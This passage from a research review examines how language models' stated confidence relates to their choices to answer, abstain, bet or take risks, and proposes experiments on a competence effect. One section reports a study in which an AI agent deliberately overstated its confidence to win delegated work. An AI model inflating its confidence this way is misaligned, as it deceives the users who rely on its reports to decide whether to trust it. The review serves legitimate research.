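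In the other experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model would stand by its answer more often when its confidence was high. Averaged over four question sets, the rank correlation between token-probability confidence and standing by the answer was 0.88 for GPT-4o mini and 0.84 for GPT-4o, but only 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Rank correlations over ten groups are noisy. Even if confidence and action were unrelated, the coefficient would typically be about 0.33 away from zero. The coefficient also doesn't measure the size of any change, so a model whose search rate fell steadily from 51% to 49% would score a perfect 1.

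Better-calibrated models weren't much more consistent. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, though an estimate from seven models is very uncertain. Consistency scores also varied with how confidence was measured, averaging 0.61 for agreement between repeated answers, 0.47 for token probabilities, and 0.36 for stated confidence. But the researchers used agreement only in the challenge experiment and stated confidence only in the other two, so these averages partly reflect differences between the tasks.

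### Penalties on a hard exam

The models failed more clearly when the numerical penalties were large. The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested kept answering as the penalty for mistakes rose, and they lost the most on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert-level questions. Each model was given 128 HLE questions at each penalty. For penalties of 10 or more, the researchers compared each model's score with the score it would have had if it had answered only when its stated confidence was at least L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty. They divided all scores by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, so answering everything wrongly scores close to −1 and abstaining on everything scores 0.

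| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-mini would have avoided about 84% of its loss by following its stated confidence. The rest came from wrong answers in which it had stated high confidence. For Qwen3-Next-Think, the two sources of loss were nearly equal. Its stated confidence averaged 94%, so answering often looked justified at a penalty of 10, where a model should answer only if its confidence is above 91%.

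These gains show that the models answered far too often, but not that their confidence could pick out the questions they would get right. At such high penalties, following their confidence mostly means abstaining. Abstaining on every HLE question would have scored 0, better than any of the ten models would have scored by following its confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-5-nano would have scored slightly lower by following its confidence, because it was underconfident there.

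The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. It explained the scoring, including 0 points for writing "ABSTAIN", but then told the model to "provide your best answer in your own words" and state its confidence. A model could treat this as an instruction to answer. Another version told models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This changed almost nothing, but that version still included a request for a best answer.

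### Can models apply the odds?

An earlier study, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), suggests that models can weigh a penalty correctly but often fail to do so while also answering a question. The researchers tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the question with a pure gamble among four options, with the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

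Wu and colleagues then split the task into separate requests to answer the question, estimate confidence, and weigh the payoffs. With a penalty of 8 points, this raised GPT-4o's average score on medical exam questions from 0.16 to 0.48. Refusing everything would have scored 0 and answering everything about 0.15, so GPT-4o must have had some success in choosing which questions to answer. Listing the three steps in a single prompt raised the score only to 0.17. But when even a blind guess was worth making, splitting the task made the models refuse too often, which lowered their average scores.

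*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loss from a bad decision into a part due to a wrong probability and a part due to an action that doesn't fit the stated probability. In the worked example with two domains, the model's accuracy in domain B was 40%, and it lost 1.5 points for each failure and 0.50 points per attempt on average. If the model stated 70% confidence and attempted the task, the whole loss would come from its estimate. If it stated 50% and still attempted the task, the whole loss would come from its decision, because 50% is below the 60% threshold for attempting.

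Their tests used artificial records of past cases, from which a model could work out the correct probability for a new case. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had no loss of either kind. Without reasoning, it often chose actions that didn't fit its stated probabilities. When the researchers supplied the probabilities, it reliably chose the right action with reasoning, and did so in 87% to 90% of cases without reasoning.

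Giving a model room to calculate therefore helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think reasons at length, yet only 12% of its decisions on HLE were consistent with its stated confidence. The artificial records also concerned outside events, and a model may find it harder to act on an estimate of its own chances of success.

Similar mismatches occur in games with hidden information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that researchers could read an accurate estimate from a model's activations in the layers where its action took shape, yet the model didn't turn that estimate into the best action. Models also failed to turn the beliefs they stated into the best action. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that belief and action can disagree even when researchers measure the belief at the moment of acting, so a change of estimate between the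 two measurements can't be the only cause.

### What decisions reveal about diagnosis

A model that acts against its stated confidence may be drawing on knowledge that the stated number leaves out, so the action isn't always a mistake. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such knowledge in four medical tasks, using DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. Each model estimated the chance that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

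In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decisions carried information about the true diagnosis that was missing from its stated probabilities. If the probabilities included all the model's information about the diagnosis, then among patients given a 60% chance of heart disease, those the model diagnosed with it would be ill no more often than those it did not. Adding the decisions to the stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for the other models. The average reduction was 16% for heart disease but only 2% for a task about children with fever.

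Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Decisions clearly did so in nine combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly broke the pattern. Stated probabilities were therefore an imperfect but useful guide to what these models would do.

Rounding may explain some of the missing information. If a model reports 60% for anything between 55% and 65%, it can make different decisions about two patients while reporting the same number for both. Random variation in the reports would have a similar effect. Neither would mean that the model holds one belief and acts on another.

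### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence may also reflect something besides a model's estimate of being right. To isolate the part unrelated to token probabilities, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token-probability confidence, then subtracted the line's prediction from the stated confidence. If the line predicts 70% and the model states 85%, for example, the remainder is 15 points. In models that don't reason at length, this remainder predicted whether a model would stand by its answer, but not whether the answer was right.

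Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, this remainder would be noise and predict neither outcome. On this view, stated confidence must also include a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness.

The result doesn't clearly rule out errors in the model's confidence estimate, though. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below a threshold, overestimating its chances on a question by 15 points will raise its stated confidence and make it more likely to stand by its answer, but no more likely to be right. The analysis shows that stated confidence and the decision to abstain share something unrelated to correctness, which could be a separate readiness to commit or an error in the model's estimate. If it is an error, the result fits the simpler view that models act on inflated confidence.

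In the reverse calculation, by contrast, token-probability confidence still predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and the decision (0.63) after Kumaran removed the part that stated confidence could explain.

The steering experiment on Gemma 4 31B tested whether the activation pattern specific to stated confidence affects the model's decision to answer or abstain. Kumaran compared Gemma's activations just after it had answered the 100 questions with the highest stated confidence with those for the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran then removed whatever the resulting pattern shared with an equivalent pattern for token-probability confidence. Using the remaining pattern to steer Gemma towards low confidence made it abstain more. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

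The part specific to token-probability confidence also changed how often Gemma abstained, so at least two separable internal signals related to confidence can affect the same decision. A researcher who measures only one of them will see some actions that appear to ignore confidence.

Much of the signal that predicts commitment seems to arise once the model has answered. Kumaran could predict the later decision with an AUROC of only 0.68 from activations at the end of the question, compared with 0.94 from those just after the answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes something similar in agents navigating text-based grid worlds. The agents reported less uncertainty around when they settled on an action, though changes in their beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in the action they preferred.

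### Misreporting confidence to win work

A model may also overstate its confidence because it is rewarded for doing so. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a game in which a user can either do a task personally or pay an AI agent to attempt it. The agent first reports its confidence, and it earns a fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails. If the user assumed that every report was honest, they would blame failures on bad luck, and the agent could claim high confidence on hard tasks without damaging its reputation. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium of the two-round game.

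The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success on each task, so it couldn't overrate itself by mistake. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real maths questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, the game doubled its overconfidence from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Its reports also became less informative. When it reported at least 90% confidence in an answer, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time within it.

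Similar incentives might affect models in ordinary use if their training rewarded them for sounding sure. However, strategic inflation can't explain the HLE results. Inflated confidence would make answering look more justified, but GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of only 51% and kept answering even when the penalty was high enough that answering required more than 90% confidence.

### Comparing the designs

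| Experiment | Confidence | How the model could hold back | Reason to hold back | Did actions follow confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, trivia | Token probability, measured beforehand | Fifth answer option | Advice to be careful | Yes |
| Kumaran | Stated and token probability, measured beforehand | Separate choice after answering | Advice to be careful, or none | Yes |
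| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | Stated, in the same reply | Declining a contract | Loss of $1 for failure | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated, in the same reply | Writing "ABSTAIN" | Penalty of 0.1 to 100 points | Poorly at high penalties |
| Pal and colleagues, bets | Stated and token probability, measured without the price | Betting less, or on the other side | Market price | Often not |
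| Pal and colleagues, search | Stated and token probability, measured separately | Calling a search tool | Advice to search if unsure | Moderately |
| Yamin and colleagues | Stated, in a separate conversation | Deferring the diagnosis | None stated | Mostly |

The kind of confidence can't by itself explain the disagreement. Stated confidence predicted decisions well in Kumaran's experiments but poorly under high penalties.

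Difficulty doesn't fully explain it either. Kumaran also used questions from HLE, and both studies tested Gemini 3 Flash. Kumaran tested 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, four of them with HLE. In 15 of the 16, stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness. But difficulty affects whether a mismatch can appear. On the school maths problems, most models stated confidence above even high thresholds, so a model that always answered looked consistent.

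The way an experiment offers abstention seems to matter more. Kumaran made abstaining a separate choice after the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues asked for an answer and mentioned abstaining in the scoring rule. Separate requests also helped in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. But a separate step isn't always necessary. In the trivia experiment, abstaining was a fifth option, and GPT-4o chose it for more than half the questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several studies in which the way of offering abstention changed behaviour more than the stakes did. In one, an explicit "I don't know" instruction sharply reduced the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered.

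Models may also respond more to advice than to numerical penalties. GPT-4o declined all those trivia questions after a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry, while a penalty of 100 points had little effect on the models tested on HLE. Both results make sense if a model compares its confidence with a threshold that barely changes with the penalty. Such a model might answer a question when it is 60% confident, whether the penalty for a mistake is 0.1 points or 100.

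You et al. found much the same combination. Their models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but responded only weakly to the cost of help. Kumaran et al. estimate that even when Gemma 3 27B followed an instructed threshold, it weighted its own confidence only about two thirds as heavily as the threshold. Researchers could test this explanation on HLE by checking whether the few abstentions fell on the questions with the lowest stated confidence.

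A model might also act on payoffs other than those in the prompt. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that the same choice can fit different losses if the model's beliefs differ. A model that answers when its stated confidence is 40% may assign a small loss to mistakes, or it may act on a higher estimate than the one it reports. Sun and colleagues cite related work in which models tended to default to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's.

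None of these experiments varies the wording, the penalty and the timing of the decision one at a time with the same models and questions, so the evidence that wording matters most comes largely from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. A direct test would measure both kinds of confidence beforehand, then vary whether the model can abstain within its answer or as a separate choice, and whether it is given a numerical penalty or advice to be careful.

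The link between confidence and action may also be stronger in some domains than in others. In the challenge experiment by Pal and colleagues, the rank correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence and its readiness to stand by an answer was 0.75 on short factual questions and −0.17 on graduate-level science. In the diagnosis tasks, decisions added far more to the stated probabilities for heart disease than for fever. If a model states 70% confidence in two domains but acts more often in one of them, it may have a lower threshold for acting there, or its stated confidence may leave out more of what drives its decisions in one domain than in the other.

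## At equal odds, do models prefer to act in familiar domains?

A model would show a competence effect if, at equal confidence and equal stakes, it acted more readily in familiar domains. No published experiment seems to have offered models matched bets on their own answers in familiar and unfamiliar domains, so nobody knows whether they have this preference. The closest evidence comes from investment choices, bets on urns, and experiments that change a model's estimate of its own ability.

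### Familiar companies and countries

Many investors keep more of their money in their home country than seems sensible, and familiarity may be one reason. Models have some similar preferences. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave models hypothetical investment cases with balanced arguments for buying and selling. Most models consistently favoured shares in large companies, and they often stuck to their first judgement when shown evidence against it.

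Large companies probably appear more often in training text, so this could be a preference for the familiar. But balanced arguments don't make the odds equal. A model may have learned that large companies fail less often, and prefer them for that reason. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites a study in which the confidence of Qwen models varied with a company's size and industry. A model that is more confident about large companies would prefer them even if its view of its own competence had no effect.

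*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that AI assistants favour American companies and other entities in their recommendations. The odds ratio in favour of American entities was close to 7 or higher in every comparison for Gemini and GPT models, and lower but still above 1 for the Chinese model DeepSeek. The tilt appeared even for electric vehicles, where Asian manufacturers lead. The study suggests that it comes mainly from training text that is mostly in English and centred on the United States. However, the assistants were making recommendations, not bets, and they may have believed that the American products were better.

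In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models an image unrelated to the payoffs, then had them choose between a safe asset and a risky one and report the probability that the risky asset was good. Positive images made models choose the risky asset more often, by 16.8 percentage points, but barely changed the probabilities they reported. So a positive association can make a model bolder even when its stated odds barely change. A familiar subject might have the same effect if models associate it with more positive material, but Zheng varied the mood of the images, not the familiarity of the subject.

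### Bets on urns

The most direct tests of how models treat unknown odds use Ellsberg's two boxes. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put his question to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, 100 times each. All 400 responses showed ambiguity aversion, whereas people's responses vary much more.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the 100 runs of each are repeated samples from one system, not 100 separate participants. Ellsberg's problem is also famous, so a model trained on many accounts of it may reproduce the usual human answer even if it doesn't avoid unknown odds in general.

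*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) used its own wording and varied the prize. In one version, the known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the unknown urn held 50 balls in an unspecified mix, and drawing red won $30. Most of the open models tested chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. A general dislike of risk doesn't explain this, at least for Qwen3-4B, because when the odds were known, that model switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more on average.

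One model, the instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B, chose mostly by the order in which the options appeared. Because the order was randomised, its choices split evenly between the urns, which looked like indifference.

Another weakness of the experiment is that only red balls paid. A model's choice of the known urn might therefore reflect an expectation that the unknown urn holds fewer than 25 red balls, rather than an aversion to ambiguity. Ellsberg's argument depends on people preferring the known urn whichever colour pays. Bini and colleagues based their question on his pair of choices, so this objection doesn't apply to their result.

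Even a perfect urn test couldn't show whether models have a competence effect, because knowledge doesn't help anyone guess the colour of a ball. Klein and colleagues note that people often avoid ambiguity in games of pure chance but prefer a bet on their own ability to a lottery with clear odds. A model that always picks the known urn might still prefer to bet on its own answers in a subject it knows well.

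We also don't know which urn a model's own confidence resembles. A model that is 70% confident in an answer might treat that figure as vague, like the odds of the unknown urn. If its aversion to ambiguity is near the maximum, it would choose the lottery in every domain, which would hide any difference between domains. Or it might treat 70% as exact and, because the lottery also offers 70%, choose at random.

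### More confidence in their own answers

In people, the competence effect concerns bets on their own judgement, so it matters whether models treat their own answers differently from answers from others. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a multiple-choice question with one of its four answer options and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message.

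Six open models gave the same answers higher confidence when those answers appeared as their own. The average increase was 15.8 percentage points when confidence was measured from token probabilities, 18.1 when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed smaller increases of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The pattern also held on school maths problems, questions about common misconceptions, and questions without listed options.

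Only one of the four answers can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between about 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between about 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. The models were overconfident in both versions, but more so when the answers appeared to be their own.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model assumes it would have given a different answer if it had been unsure. That assumption would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but it was false here because the researchers had placed all four answers, including the wrong ones, in the model's turn. The wording may also have contributed, because at least one version of the prompt used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

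This effect raises a model's confidence, but doesn't by itself show that the model acts more readily at a given level of confidence. The reported results are also averages over all 57 subjects in the main question set, so they don't show whether the increase is larger in subjects the models know well. If it is, models would overrate themselves more in those subjects when judging their own answers than when judging a user's.

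### Trained beliefs about competence

A more direct approach is to change what a model has learned about its own ability and see whether it then answers more or fewer questions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The reactions came from a speaker who felt incapable in one version and capable in another. In other versions, the speaker felt worthless, worthy, unlovable or lovable.

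The researchers then added "I don't know" to the options in 817 multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to that option. They used five sets of trained models, three of them based on Llama 3.1 8B. The probability was 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points higher in the "incapable" versions than in the "capable" ones.

The two versions knew about the same amount, since their accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points when "I don't know" wasn't an option. On questions that both versions of Qwen3-8B had answered correctly, the incapable version gave "I don't know" an average probability of 20.3%, compared with 3.6% for the capable version. The phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 replies used to train the incapable version, so the model can't have learned to choose that answer mainly by copying.

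Lower confidence is an obvious explanation, since the incapable versions stated less confidence than the capable ones. Training models to feel worthless also lowered their stated confidence, so it can help test this explanation. If stated confidence were the whole explanation, two kinds of training that lower it equally should raise the rate of "I don't know" answers equally.

| Model | Versions compared | Difference in stated confidence (scale of 1 to 9) | Difference in "I don't know" (points) |
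|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of three sets | Incapable and capable | −2.3 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of three sets | Worthless and worthy | −2.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Incapable and capable | −1.5 | +15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Worthless and worthy | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Incapable and capable | −0.7 | +11.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Worthless and worthy | −1.4 | +7.4 |

In Llama and Qwen, the two kinds of training lowered stated confidence by nearly the same amount, but training on incapability increased "I don't know" answers much more. In Gemma, training on incapability increased these answers more even though it lowered confidence less. A belief about competence therefore seems to affect a model's readiness to answer in a way that its stated confidence doesn't capture. This is the best available hint that models could have something like a competence effect.

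This is only a hint, because the researchers measured stated confidence in a separate task, and stated confidence is an imperfect measure. The training may have lowered the model's internal estimate of being right in a way that the stated numbers don't show. The belief was also about competence in general rather than in a particular domain. To test for a competence effect, researchers could train one version of a model to rate itself capable in law and incapable in chemistry, train another version to do the reverse, and compare how the two act on questions where their confidence is equal.

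The evidence on persistence is weaker. When told that their answer to a maths problem was wrong, the incapable versions were 9.2 to 13.9 points more likely than the capable ones to stop trying. Wu, Li and colleagues had predicted that this pair would differ more than the other two pairs, and it did in all five sets. But in two sets, the worthless and worthy versions differed by almost as much, with a gap less than 1 point smaller. So stopping may reflect a generally negative view of oneself more than a belief about competence.

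### Roles given in a prompt

Developers often tell a model in the prompt that it is an expert, which might make it bolder without any training. Bini and colleagues added a single sentence telling 12 models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice. On questions about preferences, including the Ellsberg question, this raised the share of rational responses by 4.3 percentage points and the share of choices made with more than 90% confidence by 6.6 points. Telling the models to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the two shares by 3.9 and 6.0 points.

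These changes are small, and the first role specified which theory the models should follow as well as suggesting expertise. The results also don't measure risk-taking, because a rational choice can be either the bolder or the more cautious one.

Wu, Li and colleagues also put the belief about competence in the prompt. Telling four models in one sentence that they were incapable, rather than capable, raised their rate of "I don't know" answers by 2.2 to 8.5 points and made them 21 to 34 points more likely to give up on hard problems. The models may only have been playing the part, but an agent that does so will still give up more often.

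Neither experiment assigned expertise in one subject and compared behaviour across subjects. A clearer test would tell one copy of a model that it is an expert tax lawyer who knows little chemistry, tell another that it is an expert chemist who knows little tax law, and give both the same questions. Researchers would have to measure confidence again under each role, since the role could change a model's estimate of its odds, as wording did for Heath and Tversky's participants.

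### Recognising a name

Studies of models' inner workings suggest a mechanism that could link familiarity to action. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found patterns in a model's activations that mark whether a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, is familiar to the model. Strengthening the pattern for unfamiliar names could make the model decline questions about familiar people, and strengthening the pattern for familiar names could make it invent facts about unfamiliar people.

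*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of internal features pushes the model towards saying that it can't answer. When the model recognises a name, other features suppress this default and let it answer. It can answer wrongly when it recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact in question. For example, when asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, it named one that the researcher hadn't written.

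In this mechanism, recognising the subject of a question can lead the model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. This resembles Heath and Tversky's explanation from habit, since training may have taught the model that questions about familiar names are usually safe to attempt.

But recognition may work by raising the model's confidence, in which case there would be no separate competence effect. To find out, researchers could strengthen the pattern for known names and measure how often the model answers and how confident it is. If it answered more often at the same confidence, familiarity would be lowering its threshold for acting. Both studies used models from 2024, and recognising a name is much narrower than being familiar with a domain.

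### A matched bet for language models

Heath and Tversky's matched bet would be easy to adapt. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) already used a similar format, in which models chose between a lottery with a stated percentage chance of winning $100 and one whose chance was described in words. The new experiment would replace the second lottery with a bet on the model's own answer.

The researchers would first choose familiar and unfamiliar domains, using either the model's ratings of its own knowledge or the amount of training text on each. Ten domains of each kind would be much better than one, because any two domains differ in many ways besides familiarity. The model would then answer questions in each domain and state its confidence, and the researchers would select answers with about 70% confidence.

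This selection can create a false competence effect. Suppose a model's average confidence is 85% in a familiar domain and 55% in an unfamiliar one, and its stated confidence varies somewhat from one request to the next. If three quarters of an answer's distance from the domain average persists when the researchers ask again, the answers that first received 70% will average

85 + 0.75 × (70 − 85) ≈ 74% in the familiar domain and

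55 + 0.75 × (70 − 55) ≈ 66% in the unfamiliar one.

The model would then seem to prefer the familiar domain when it was only following its usual confidence. To avoid this, the researchers should ask for the model's confidence several times, use some of the replies to select answers, and average the rest to set the lottery's odds.

The answer should also appear as the model's own both when the model states its confidence and when it bets. If the researchers measured confidence with the answer in a user's message, the measured confidence would probably be too low. The lottery would then offer worse odds than the model really gives its answer, so the model would seem to favour its own judgement in every domain.

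The bet should come in a new conversation that doesn't mention the earlier confidence figure. If "70%" appears beside both options, the model may only compare the two numbers. The wording should avoid Ellsberg's boxes, which will be in the model's training data. Each pair of options should appear in both orders. Fox and Tversky found that comparisons can affect people's choices, so some trials should show familiar and unfamiliar bets side by side and others one at a time.

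One matched lottery per answer isn't enough, because a model with strong ambiguity aversion would always choose it. The researchers should vary the lottery's chance of winning, q, and fit the curve

probability of betting on own answer = σ(k(c + f_d − q)).

Here c is the model's stated confidence, q is the lottery's chance of winning, and f_d is the model's extra preference for betting on itself in domain d, in percentage points. The model is indifferent between its own answer and the lottery when q = c + f_d. For example, if c is 70% and f_d is 6 points, it would choose the lottery only if q were above 76%. A competence effect means f_d is higher in familiar domains. Ambiguity aversion alone would lower f_d by the same amount in every domain.

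### What the results could look like

In the following invented example, the model states 70% confidence in every answer, and the lottery also offers a 70% chance. The model is right 66% of the time in the familiar domain and 50% in the unfamiliar one, and k is 1/7 per percentage point. Within each domain, its choices are unrelated to which answers are right.

| Possible result | f_d, familiar / unfamiliar | Bets on own answer, familiar / unfamiliar | Wins per 100 bets, familiar / unfamiliar |
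|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its stated confidence | 0 / 0 | 50% / 50% | 68.0 / 60.0 |
| Avoids ambiguity equally everywhere | −20 / −20 | 5% / 5% | 69.8 / 69.0 |
| Has a competence effect | +6 / −6 | 70% / 30% | 67.2 / 64.0 |
| Prefers unfamiliar domains | −6 / +6 | 30% / 70% | 68.8 / 56.0 |
| Acts on its true accuracy | −4 / −20 | 36% / 5% | 68.6 / 69.0 |
| Always picks the first option | none | 50% / 50% | 68.0 / 60.0 |

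The first and last rows are identical at this lottery, which is why Olmo3-7B looked indifferent, but changing the odds would separate them. If the lottery offered 90%, a model that followed its stated confidence would bet on its own answer only about 5% of the time, while one that always picked the first option would still do so half the time.

The fifth row is harder to distinguish from a competence effect. A model's decisions can draw on knowledge that its stated confidence leaves out, as the medical experiments by Yamin and colleagues suggest. A model that knew its true accuracy would favour its answers in the familiar domain for a good reason. But a model with an ambiguity aversion of 12 points and a competence effect of 8 points in each direction would have the same values of f_d, since −12 + 8 = −4 and −12 − 8 = −20.

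To separate these two explanations, the researchers would need familiar and unfamiliar domains where the model's accuracy is equal as well as its stated confidence. If accuracy were 60% in both, a model that acted on its true accuracy would have an f_d of −10 in each, while the model with the competence effect would still have −4 and −20.

The example also shows that a competence effect needn't be harmful. The model with this effect wins an average of 65.6 bets per 100 over the two domains, compared with 64.0 for the model that follows its stated confidence, because it avoids betting where it overrates itself most. If the accuracies were reversed, with 50% in the familiar domain and 66% in the unfamiliar one, the competence effect would reduce its wins to 62.4. The original accuracies are closer to the pattern in programming languages, where models overrated themselves more in the rare ones,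 while the reversed accuracies are closer to the results for Heath and Tversky's students, who lost money by betting on their strong subject.

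## Does a model's appetite for risk differ between domains?

A model might act more readily in one domain because its training rewarded boldness there, regardless of how it rates its own competence. Suppose training penalizes failed code lightly, because the model can try again, but penalizes wrong medical answers heavily. If each success earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and each failure loses 0.25 points in programming and 4 points in medicine, the model should attempt programming tasks when its confidence is above 0.25/1.25 = 20% and medical questions when it is above 4/5 = 80%. A model that kept these thresholds in ordinary use would attempt a programming task at 60% confidence but decline a medical question at the same confidence.

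If a model had a greater appetite for risk in programming than in medicine, and also knew programming better, an observer could easily mistake the difference in appetite for a competence effect. But a difference in appetite should also appear when the model bets at known odds on outside events, such as whether a patient will recover or a program will crash. A competence effect should appear only when the model is betting on its own judgement.

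### What models report about five kinds of risk

Psychologists compare people's risk-taking across domains with a questionnaire called the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT). Its standard version lists 30 activities, such as taking a skydiving class or claiming questionable tax deductions, from five domains: ethics, finance, health and safety, recreation, and social life. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each activity and, separately, how risky it seems. Asking both questions helps show whether someone avoids skydiving because it seems very dangerous or because they avoid even small dangers.

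*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to both parts with published results from people. The models rated ethical and health risks as far graver than people did. They also rated recreational risks such as extreme sports as serious, but they often reported more willingness to take risks than people did. So a model's rating of a risk didn't reliably determine whether it said it would take that risk. One possible reason is that the models expected larger benefits from the activities, but the study didn't measure expected benefits.

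The study covers 20 models from 2024 or earlier. It converts their answers into "rationality" scores, which are higher when a model reports less risk-taking and rates dangers as greater. By that standard, the most rational respondent would refuse every risk, so the scores are a poor measure of judgement.

An earlier study, *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024), used a 50-item version of the questionnaire and found that models' answers were fairly stable over five repetitions. Across the five domains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed the most cautious model and the small Llama 3.2 3B the least cautious. The questionnaire may therefore partly measure each model's general appetite for risk.

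### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A language model can't act on its answers about physical risks such as skydiving, so researchers have to check its answers against choices it can make. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did this by steering the activations of four small open models and measuring their behaviour in two gambling tasks. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to inflate a balloon that may burst.

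Steering patterns built from descriptions of risk-takers and related personality types clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but didn't clearly change the gambling choices in any of 40. Patterns built from a model's own gambling choices changed those choices in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaire. They also kept only about 7% of their effect on the other gambling task. If two simple gambling tasks have so little in common inside these models, a result from either may not carry over to law or medicine.

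Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models' questionnaire answers predict how often they advise people to take risks. They tested 54 models and kept the 29 whose answers were competent and consistent enough to interpret. These 29 models then gave advice on 508 dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to start a new career. Each extra point on DOSPERT's seven-point scale was associated with an increase of 5 percentage points in the share of replies that recommended the riskier option. The models' choices between lotteries and guaranteed payments didn't predict their advice.

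The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Advice on a personal dilemma is more like a questionnaire item than a gamble, so a questionnaire may predict how a model talks about risk but not how it bets.

Most Anthropic models in the study by Fish and colleagues reported being fairly willing to take risks but were cautious in lotteries with large prizes. Claude Opus 5 rated its likelihood of going whitewater rafting at 5 out of 7, but preferred a guaranteed $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Fish and colleagues suggest that these models are open to new experiences but careful with money, which would be a difference between domains. However, they got similar results using only the financial questions from the DOSPERT questionnaire, so the subject alone can't explain the split. DOSPERT describes situations without giving odds, while the lotteries state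 the odds exactly, and this difference may matter more than the subject.

When Fish and colleagues used prizes of $10, models often treated the choice as a maths problem and picked the option with the higher average payoff. The researchers needed prizes of at least $1,000 to bring out differences between models.

### Stakes at known odds

A bet at stated odds can measure risk appetite without involving self-assessment. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts such a bet from the Cambridge Gambling Task, a psychological test. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, which are split between red and blue in ratios from 6 to 4 up to 9 to 1. The player sees the split, then stakes a share of their points on the colour of the box that hides the coin.

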